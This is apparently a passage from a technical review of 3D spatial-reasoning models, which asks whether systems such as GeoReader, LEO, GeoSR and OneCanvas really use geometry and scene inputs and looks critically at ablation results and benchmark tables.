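GeoReader's answers clearly depend on the camera positions. Wrong positions reduce its performance more than missing ones, as expected if the model relies on the positions it receives. 3DThinker's answers hardly depend on its geometric features, although it had learned to produce them. In this case attention was consistent with these results, since GeoReader gave its geometric tokens more attention than 3DThinker did, but *GeoReader* compares attention on only one question.

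Ma and colleagues shuffled and removed the 3D input only for the ordinary version of LEO. If reweighting made LEO rely more on the scene, shuffling the scene should lower the reweighted version's SQA3D score by more than the 5.5 points that the ordinary version lost.

### Pairing each question with the wrong room

Li and colleagues, who built ScanQA-Choice, changed the training data instead of the loss. Their dataset, 3D-RDQA, pairs each multiple-choice question with a copy that uses 3D data from a different room. The right answer to the copy is always a new option, E. A model that doesn't use the scene can't distinguish the two versions.

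They trained a model on these pairs and tested it on ordinary questions, to which E is never the answer.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, with the scene | 89.8 |
| Ordinary questions, without the scene | 89.6 |
| Pairs, without the scene | 0 |
| Pairs, with the scene, mixed at random | 42.9 |
| Pairs, with the scene, both versions in the same batch | 59.0 |
| The same, with an extra pretraining stage on the pairs | 76.3 |

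The scene made no difference after ordinary training but made a large difference after training on pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that the model can use 3D data, but that ordinary training hardly requires it to.

The 0% is less dramatic than it looks, because the model may know as much about typical answers as before. Half of the training examples have the answer E, so a model without the scene should give E a probability of about 50%. Even if it can guess the usual answer nine times out of ten, it gives that answer a probability of only about 45%, so it picks E every time.

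The other scores are hard to interpret because the test contains no mismatched rooms. A model that treated every room as the right one could guess the usual answer and score about 90%, as the ordinary model does. The test would have to include both versions of each question to show that a model can tell the rooms apart. Even then, the model might only need to recognise objects. If a question mentions a bathtub and the room is an office, the model can choose E without knowing where anything is. Moving the furniture within the same room to create the mismatch would test layout better.

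### Hiding the pictures during training

Reweighting and mismatched rooms mainly discourage guessing from the text. In *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage reliance on appearance. Their system, GeoSR, receives ordinary image tokens, plus geometry tokens from a network that estimates 3D structure from the video. In about half of the training steps, they hid 80% of the image tokens so that the model had to get more of its information from the geometry. They also added a gate that controls how much each source contributes.

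| Training | VSI-Bench (%) | DSR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No geometry tokens | 49.8 | 64.0 |
| Geometry tokens, ordinary method | 50.2 | 62.8 |
| Geometry tokens and gate | 50.9 | 64.9 |
| Geometry tokens, gate and hiding | 51.9 | 66.1 |

DSR-Bench contains questions about moving objects and cameras. Adding geometry tokens in the ordinary way barely helped on VSI-Bench and slightly hurt on DSR-Bench, which supports the team's suspicion that models tend not to use them. With the gate, hiding image tokens added only about one point on each benchmark. With the ordinary method of combining the tokens, it added 1.9 points on DSR-Bench but lowered the VSI-Bench score by 0.2. Hiding part of the input can also help by making a model less dependent on details of the training data, so these small gains don't show that the model was relying on appearance cues.

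### Practising on objects without names

A model could also learn geometry before it learns what real rooms are usually like. *OneCanvas* (Baranowski, Chen and Nießner, 2026) places image features from all views of a room on one panoramic canvas, together with their 3D positions. Before training on real rooms, the model trains on an otherwise empty canvas with boxes at random positions.

Every part of a box carries the same image feature, drawn at random from a real scan, and the question uses a copy of that feature in place of a name like "door". The model therefore can't estimate a box's size from the typical height of a door. It has to work out distances, directions, routes, counts and what is visible from where. The team also controls the answers. For example, odd and even counts are equally common, and questions about whether one box can be seen from another always include a third box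 that might block the view, so the model can't infer the answer from the number of boxes.

With this stage, OneCanvas scored 71.3% on VSI-Bench, compared with 68.5% without it. Two thirds of the gain came from route planning, which rose from 45.4% to 60.8%. The pretraining includes route questions in a similar fill-in format, so practice with the format may explain some of that rise. Distance estimates improved by nearly 6 points, while the score on object size, which is easy to guess from the object's name, fell by about 2.

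To check whether removing the names matters, Baranowski and colleagues repeated the pretraining with real objects that the questions referred to by name. This version scored 70.2%, a difference of 1.1 points from the nameless version. That difference is too small to be convincing, because three further runs of the nameless version scored between 69.9% and 71.0%. There is stronger evidence that the pretraining as a whole helps, since all three runs beat the version without it.

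OneCanvas scored 65.3% on SQA3D under exact match, and there is good evidence that it uses the observer's position. It normally centres its canvas on the observer and turns it to match the facing direction. When the canvas was centred on the room instead, without retraining, the score fell to 61.2%, and on questions starting with "Which" it fell from 72.6% to 56.7%. LEO, by contrast, did almost as well without the description of the situation. OneCanvas has an easier task, because it receives the observer's exact position and direction from the benchmark's annotations instead of having to work them out from the text.
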